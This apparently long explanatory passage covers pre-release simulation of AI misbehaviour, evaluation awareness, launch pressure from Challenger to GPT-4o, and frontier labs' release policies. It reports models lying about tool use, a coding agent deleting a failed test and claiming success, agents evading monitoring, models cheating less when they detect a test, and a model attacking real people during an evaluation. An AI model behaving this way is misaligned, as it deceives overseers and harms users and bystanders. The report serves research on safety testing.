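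An automated audit searches the model's replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of replies with a particular fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, developers using the API and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

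For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior, meaning that they put the forecasts and the scoring method on record before looking at the results. These are six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
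| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but that rate more than doubled. This error is worrying because emotional reliance is probably the closest of the 20 categories to the flattery of April 2025.

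The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that release, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But the fault was fairly common, and one success is weak evidence of how many other faults the audit would find.

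OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

#### Comparison with older tests

OpenAI's usual test for launch decisions, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared it with a simulation on 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 12 of the cases (92 percent), the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

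Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. The test had found no failures in that category for any of the models, so it could not predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall. In real use, there had been a few cases per 100,000 replies.

The 92 percent figure overstates how useful the method would be to someone deciding on a release, because they can't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the older test in 16. However, a wrong direction matters little when the change is tiny.

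The simulation also did not consistently beat the much simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer to the actual rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its predictions were closer in eight. The simulation therefore helps most with unusual releases, when a company most needs a warning.

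The team preregistered its forecasts, but made some of them after the release. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the forecasts were still blind. Williams and colleagues report that they later found two mistakes in the comparison figures, and that correcting them made the simulation look worse.

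#### What replay cannot find

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem it says it has since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Like Anthropic's staff with Claude Code, the researchers had been testing something slightly different from what users got.

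OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that limit would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

The method also simulates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user and a new model influence each other over a long conversation. And old conversations won't include anything that people start doing only because the new model makes it possible.

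Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and contact other systems, and an untested model with access to the real systems could do damage. OpenAI had another AI model imitate these systems' responses for 120,000 sessions by its own employees. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, after the imitator got the original session, the matching code, examples of past responses and read-only access to outside services.

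Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 of these conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample that size has a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects 0.003 percent of replies. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

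Some agents' faults are too common for rarity to explain why a test would miss them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent and of misrepresenting success in another 2 percent or so. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as finished. At a rate of 2 percent, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once in about 150 typical sessions, as long as someone checks what the agent actually did.

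### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording each test prompt as a pass or a fail loses information. A model might comply with one dangerous request once in a thousand attempts and never comply with another, but it would probably pass a single trial of either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, that instead estimates the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful answer, called its *elicitation probability*.

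Much of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to cause a failure. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability of failure among them tends to rise. To predict this rise, the researchers convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They found that among the riskiest prompts, this score increases in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

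For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A company could predict this increase even if no prompt in its test had produced a harmful answer.

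Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with AI-written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They got within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72 percent of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they make an unsafe model look safe. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

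Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers generated full answers and searched them for key words. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

Small risks add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

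The researchers tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the original sample contained. A company that tests 10,000 prompts and then handles a billion messages would have to forecast 100 times further. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when something fails. They did not check a forecast against a real release, since simulating millions or billions of messages would have cost too much.

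OpenAI's later research has not filled that gap. Williams and colleagues cite this method and a 2026 paper by Rico Angell and others on estimating rare risks among possible ways to extend Deployment Simulation to rarer faults, but they leave this extension for future versions.

### Models that recognize a test

All these methods rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in real use. A language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. None of the companies blamed evaluation awareness for the failures in the table, but it could make future tests less reliable.

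Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py".

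A model may be able to recognize a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment 26.8 percent of the time. In real conversations, it did so 0.018 percent of the time, and in replayed ones even less often. This is a strong argument for testing models on replayed conversations, although a model could also recognize a test without writing that down.

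Newer models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being evaluated or that it behaved any differently.

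The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. That would affect Deployment Simulation too, since its graders read the model's reasoning to detect deception. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

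#### Does awareness change behavior?

Some models apparently cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating sharply, from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

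Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

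Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that the task was a benchmark and also hinted at what it measured.

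A model may also do something harmful because it believes it is in a test and nothing is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

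That belief doesn't fully excuse the behavior, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, its answer was that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior should be interpreted more cautiously. If a model classifies nearly all of 10,000 prompts as tests and passes every one, the 0.03 percent bound applies only to situations it would also classify as tests.

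## How deadlines, audiences and rivals affect the decision

People at Uber knew that the company's test cars could not brake hard in an emergency, and some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the April 2025 update before its release. In such cases, the decision depends on how people weigh a known or suspected fault against their reasons for going ahead, which often include a deadline, an audience or a competitor.

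### Four ways pressure distorts a decision

An audience can shift a team's goal toward making the system look good. That usually fits well enough with safety but sometimes conflicts with it. For example, a hard stop can save a pedestrian, but it spoils a demonstration ride like the one Uber planned for its chief executive.

Testing usually comes last, so if development runs late and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. Suppose this cuts the test for the hypothetical pharmacy chatbot, which mishandled 1.9 percent of dose questions, from 1,000 questions to 200. The same limit of 0.5 percent now allows one mishandled question, and the chatbot has about an 11 percent chance of passing (0.981²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.019 × 0.981¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.11), compared with almost no chance in the full test.

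Pressure can also shift the burden of proof. Normally, the people who want to release a system have to show that it is ready. Once everyone expects the launch, the people who want to wait may have to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is too thin to prove either, this shift means the system is released instead of delayed.

Warnings can also get lost before they reach the person who decides. An engineer's worry about a part in cold weather may become "one open issue" in a manager's summary and be left out of the next summary up. Every manager shortens what they pass on, and a deadline leaves less time for questions, so this can happen without anyone lying.

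Shifted burdens and lost warnings are hard to see from outside. The best-documented example of both comes from spaceflight.

### The night before Challenger's launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The forecast was well below freezing, and the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

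NASA managers criticized the recommendation on a conference call, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers were not given a vote. A normal review required the contractor to prove that launching was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe.

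The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. In the discussion that night, people compared only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been less than half a percent.

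The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument, because Mulloy considered it settled at his level and did not report it to them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Her account begins in 1981, when hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers studied it, decided there was enough margin and kept flying. They did the same when worse damage appeared, and each safe return made the next case look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept something it once considered abnormal.

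Vaughan explained the shifted burden of proof in a similar way. NASA's reviewers demanded numbers for any technical claim, which normally exposed weak arguments for flying. That night they demanded them for an argument to wait, which rested on experience and a few data points. She called the loss of warnings *structural secrecy*, because the division of work and the layers of summaries kept the doubts from senior officials, though nobody deliberately concealed them.

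The main criticism of Vaughan is that she puts too much weight on culture and too little on power. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. The commission's finding that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer" gives it some support.

Vaughan's account convincingly explains the years of accepted damage, but Perrow's objection fits the final vote better, because Thiokol's managers left out the people who knew the seals best. Reviewers who took no part in the earlier decisions could guard against the normalization Vaughan describes, but preventing the abuse of authority Perrow describes requires engineers who can stop a launch.

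Something like normalization may have happened with GPT-4o. Altman thought the version before the April 2025 update was already too flattering. Testers who compare each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift, because each change looks small.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

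An anonymous member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had tested the model extensively, held back some multimedia features for more safety work and committed to allowing more time in the future.

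The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. In April, the team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Some version was therefore likely to launch on the planned date whatever the results, and employees expected the new one to pass. The fallback also made it easier to act on a bad result, because OpenAI would not have had to cancel the launch.

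But a fallback helps only if the testers find the problem and someone has time to understand it. The shortened schedule affected the review as well as the tests. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its analysis.

### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this reckless. OpenAI told the Financial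 Times that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A computer can run thousands of prompts overnight, and a modest update may need less testing than a new generation of models. Calendar time matters more when people are looking for faults nobody has thought of. If a team takes 30 days on average to find a particular fault, it has a 21 percent chance of finding it in a week (1 − e^(−7/30) ≈ 0.21) but would almost certainly find it in six months. Four such teams would have a 61 percent chance of finding it in a week, as long as they didn't all try the same things.

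OpenAI began rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update 13 days after the report appeared, but the two may not be connected. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and spending more days on its other tests would not have added one.

### The resignation of October 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He said he didn't stay to change this because he and his colleagues were too busy sprinting to consider big changes, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*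 (2026) reports.

Robinson also criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that it guarantees periodic failures and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as the people who run nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping planes or reactors safe.

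OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also said OpenAI was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Robinson's experience of 12 launches makes him a good witness to the pace of work. He described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, so he doesn't seem to be writing out of resentment. But the press coverage of his essay mentions no launch in which OpenAI set aside a particular warning to meet a deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which a later release date would not have prevented.

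Some evidence also supports OpenAI's reply. In August, the company said it was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might misuse it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It canceled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay appeared. Canceling it probably hurt the company less than it would have a few years earlier. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that three other GPT-6 models were released that September. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that OpenAI said more were coming soon. Frequent releases make it easier to skip one, but they also produce the constant sprint that Robinson described, so both he and the company may be right.

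### Warnings and departures

Several people who might have warned OpenAI's leaders have left the company. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI disbanded or lost between May 2024 and February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams also left in the summer of 2026, as the company prepared to list its shares.

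Departures alone are weak evidence that a company suppressed warnings, because people also leave for better offers. Former employees have made more specific complaints. Jan Leike, who resigned days after GPT-4o's first launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. But a company can discourage staff from publishing and still listen to them in launch meetings.

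Evidence from other labs is more limited. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026), but this is too general to link to a release. Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's hidden safeguard is more useful, because the company said that a visible one would have taken longer to make robust, so its wish to release quickly influenced the design. Reports of a "code red" and a 100-day target at Google show that the company hurried before releasing Bard, but they don't establish what effect this had.

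OpenAI may be prominent here because its former employees are more willing to talk to reporters, rather than because it is under more pressure than its rivals.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

Evidence that a company was in a hurry is different from evidence that the hurry changed its decision.

| Case | Evidence of pressure | Evidence that it changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Strong: internal emails, documents and interviews | Moderate for one-person crews, which let Uber run more cars; weak for the braking |
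| Google's Bard, 2023 | Moderate: press reports, one from before the launch | Weak: no account of who checked the advertisement |
| GPT-4o's first launch, 2024 | Strong: insiders, and a company representative who agreed that time was tight | Strong for shorter tests; none for the choice to launch |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | Weak: general competition, after a year of trials | None |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Moderate: interviews about the importance of return visits; no known deadline | Moderate: OpenAI cited users' positive response |
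| Tesla's robotaxis and Cybercab | Weak: public sales goals | None: Tesla hasn't published its criteria |
| Meta's glasses and the humanoids on stage | Moderate: a live audience, usually on a fixed date | None: no account of skipped tests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Moderate: Anthropic's stated wish to release quickly | Moderate for the hidden safeguard; weak for the jailbreak |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | None: the company wanted faster, cheaper and shorter responses | None |

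The Claude Code failure is the best argument against blaming every failure on a deadline. Anthropic tested one of the three changes for several weeks and still missed the harm. By contrast, OpenAI rushed the tests for GPT-4o's first launch, and no catastrophe of the kind they covered is known to have followed. That outcome doesn't justify the schedule, just as a safe shuttle flight didn't show that a damaged O-ring was acceptable.

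### Competition and the cost of waiting

A company can move its own deadline, but it can't stop competitors from releasing their products. Shah argues in *Ship It, Then Apologize* that companies gain from shipping first while other people bear most of the harm from a recall. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5, for example, suddenly needed a replacement. The argument is partly right, but the companies are hurt too. Anthropic lost its best public model for more than two weeks, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply after the Bard error, though partly for other reasons.

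An agreement might help if every lab would prefer a slower pace but none wants to slow down alone. Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and that Altman backed him. Ha mentions a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Some labs' release policies also include clauses about what they may do if a rival releases a risky model.

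### The case for deadlines and early release

Deadlines can improve testing as well as shorten it. Because OpenAI's preparedness team knew when GPT-4o would launch, it held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities to start when the model arrived. Without a date, people can put off such preparations, and a perfectionist team may never release anything.

Delay can also keep people on a worse product. Each extra week of testing GPT-5 would have left users with GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic.

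Early release reveals faults that tests miss, as it did when strange searches confused AI Overviews. This is a good argument for releasing a product to a few users when the company can quickly reverse any faults. It doesn't justify sending an update to 500 million people in two days, since a much smaller group could have revealed the update's flattery. The argument is even weaker for faults that kill someone or give attackers a new ability, and Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants is most persuasive for those faults.

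Famous failures are also poor evidence against deadlines, because nearly every product launch, successful or not, has a deadline, an audience or a rival. Looking only at the failures repeats the mistake made before the Challenger launch, when engineers compared only the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings.

### Data that could settle the question

To find out how often pressure does harm, researchers would need records of successful, delayed and canceled launches as well as failed ones. For each launch, a lab could record the original date and any changes to it, the time between the final version and the release, the share of planned tests completed, and any serious fault found within three months of release.

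Even honest records could mislead, because a lab may choose which releases get tight deadlines. Deadlines would look harmless if the lab set them for easy updates, and dangerous if it set them for its most ambitious models. Dates that outsiders set, such as the opening of a trade show or a rival's surprise launch, would give a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how ready the system is.

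Robinson's 12 launches are also far too few to show whether hurried launches have serious faults more often. If 10 percent of unhurried launches and 20 percent of hurried ones had a serious fault, researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To reach that number, several companies would have to pool their records, including those of small updates.

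Warnings that never reach the person in charge are easier to measure. Before each decision, that person could write down every concern they had heard about the system, and someone else could compare the list with the concerns the testers had written down. A lab could do this at its next launch, and it would learn whether warnings had been lost even if the launch went well.

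## Release gates for frontier AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. All three cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and leave ordinary faults to other procedures. OpenAI could have followed its policy and still released the update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Labs therefore also need release gates for ordinary faults, but the published policies show who can stop a release over a severe risk.

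### Three policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the level called High in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

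OpenAI applies the framework. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and it told the public within a day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's main weakness is the word "sufficiently". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

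According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to maintain or improve its current protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Beyond that, it weighs a model's risks against its benefits in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, and it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

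Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

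Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists capability levels at which a model could cause significant or severe harm. Once a model reaches one, Google releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't say who makes up this function or who can overrule it. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

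| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What can block a release | High capability without sufficient safeguards | Benefits that don't justify the risks | Unacceptable remaining risk at a listed capability level |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |
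| Who can overrule | Board | Board and Trust, but only if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Not stated |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for major new agents and for Critical models in development | Yes, for models with significantly greater risks | Only high-risk internal use, and not for the risk of misuse |
| Can a rival's release loosen the rules? | Yes, under three conditions | Yes, because some promises depend on rivals | Yes, as one factor in judging risk |

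All three companies allow themselves to respond to a careless competitor, but OpenAI sets the clearest limits. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google may count the added risk of its own model as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public, but it doesn't promise to announce when it does this.

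Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads with such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions. But if a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic argues that if only responsible companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it leaves the policy weakest in a close race, when companies face the most pressure to release.

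### What the US government can test

On June 2, 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

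After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its models and their safeguards whenever a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's testers. Anthropic did not promise to wait for approval. In early November, officials would not release information on how the testing framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

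The government has evidence and the power to stop a model, which are two parts of a deployment gate, but it has published no criteria. Labs therefore can't tell in advance what they have to achieve, and the public can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on September 29, 2026, includes independent audits, but every commitment is voluntary, so it creates no binding release gate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

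Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

### Eight practices and their costs

The failures of cars, chatbots and coding tools support practices that a lab could adopt without waiting for a law.

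| Practice | Failure it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before the launch date | OpenAI released GPT-5 with known faults and gave no threshold for accepting them | A badly chosen limit can hold a good release |
| Let someone outside the launch team decide | Uber's head of operations ran the test drives and was also responsible for judging their risk | The decider knows the product less well and needs time to learn |
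| Test the exact configuration that users will get | Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code | A late change means repeating tests |
| Test all the changes together | OpenAI's April 2025 changes had looked good separately | If the combination fails, finding the cause takes more tests |
| Answer experts' objections in writing | OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was off, but the company launched it | Some objections will be wrong and still cause delay |
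| Release in stages, with a stop rule | The GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days | Most users wait longer, and staff have to support two versions |
| Rehearse the rollback | OpenAI took about a day to go back, and the earlier version also flattered users | The old version takes up computing power |
| Let outside reviewers finish first | Anthropic released Fable 5 while the UK AI Security Institute was still testing it | The launch depends on someone else's schedule, and more people learn company secrets |

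#### Criteria and the person who applies them

A lab can write down its criteria early and then change them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The May 26 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026), and Fable 5 came out two weeks later. The company explained that the new wording better matched the threat, and that may well be right. But outsiders can't tell whether staff had already seen the model's results when they changed the wording. A lab could avoid this doubt by freezing its criteria when final testing starts and applying any revision only to the next model. It could still correct a serious error in a criterion if it published an explanation.

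The person who approves a release doesn't have to be a safety specialist, but their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the launch date. A chief executive is formally outside the launch team but still answers to investors for the company's growth. One solution is to let a senior safety officer hold any release, and let the chief executive overrule the hold only in a written decision sent to the board. The company could still launch over the officer's objection, but it would be hard to claim later that the objection had been vague.

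#### Testing what will ship

A language model's configuration includes its system message, amount of reasoning, tools, memory feature and safeguards. A lab can record these when testing begins and compare the record with what it is about to release. If something differs, staff repeat the tests that the difference could affect.

If an update with five changes fails testing, the lab can often find the cause by repeating the test five times, leaving out a different change each time. If two changes are harmless alone but harmful together, leaving out either one makes the problem disappear, so the test identifies both. The method can fail when several changes each cause the same fault, because removing only one of them won't fix it.

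#### Objections and outside reviewers

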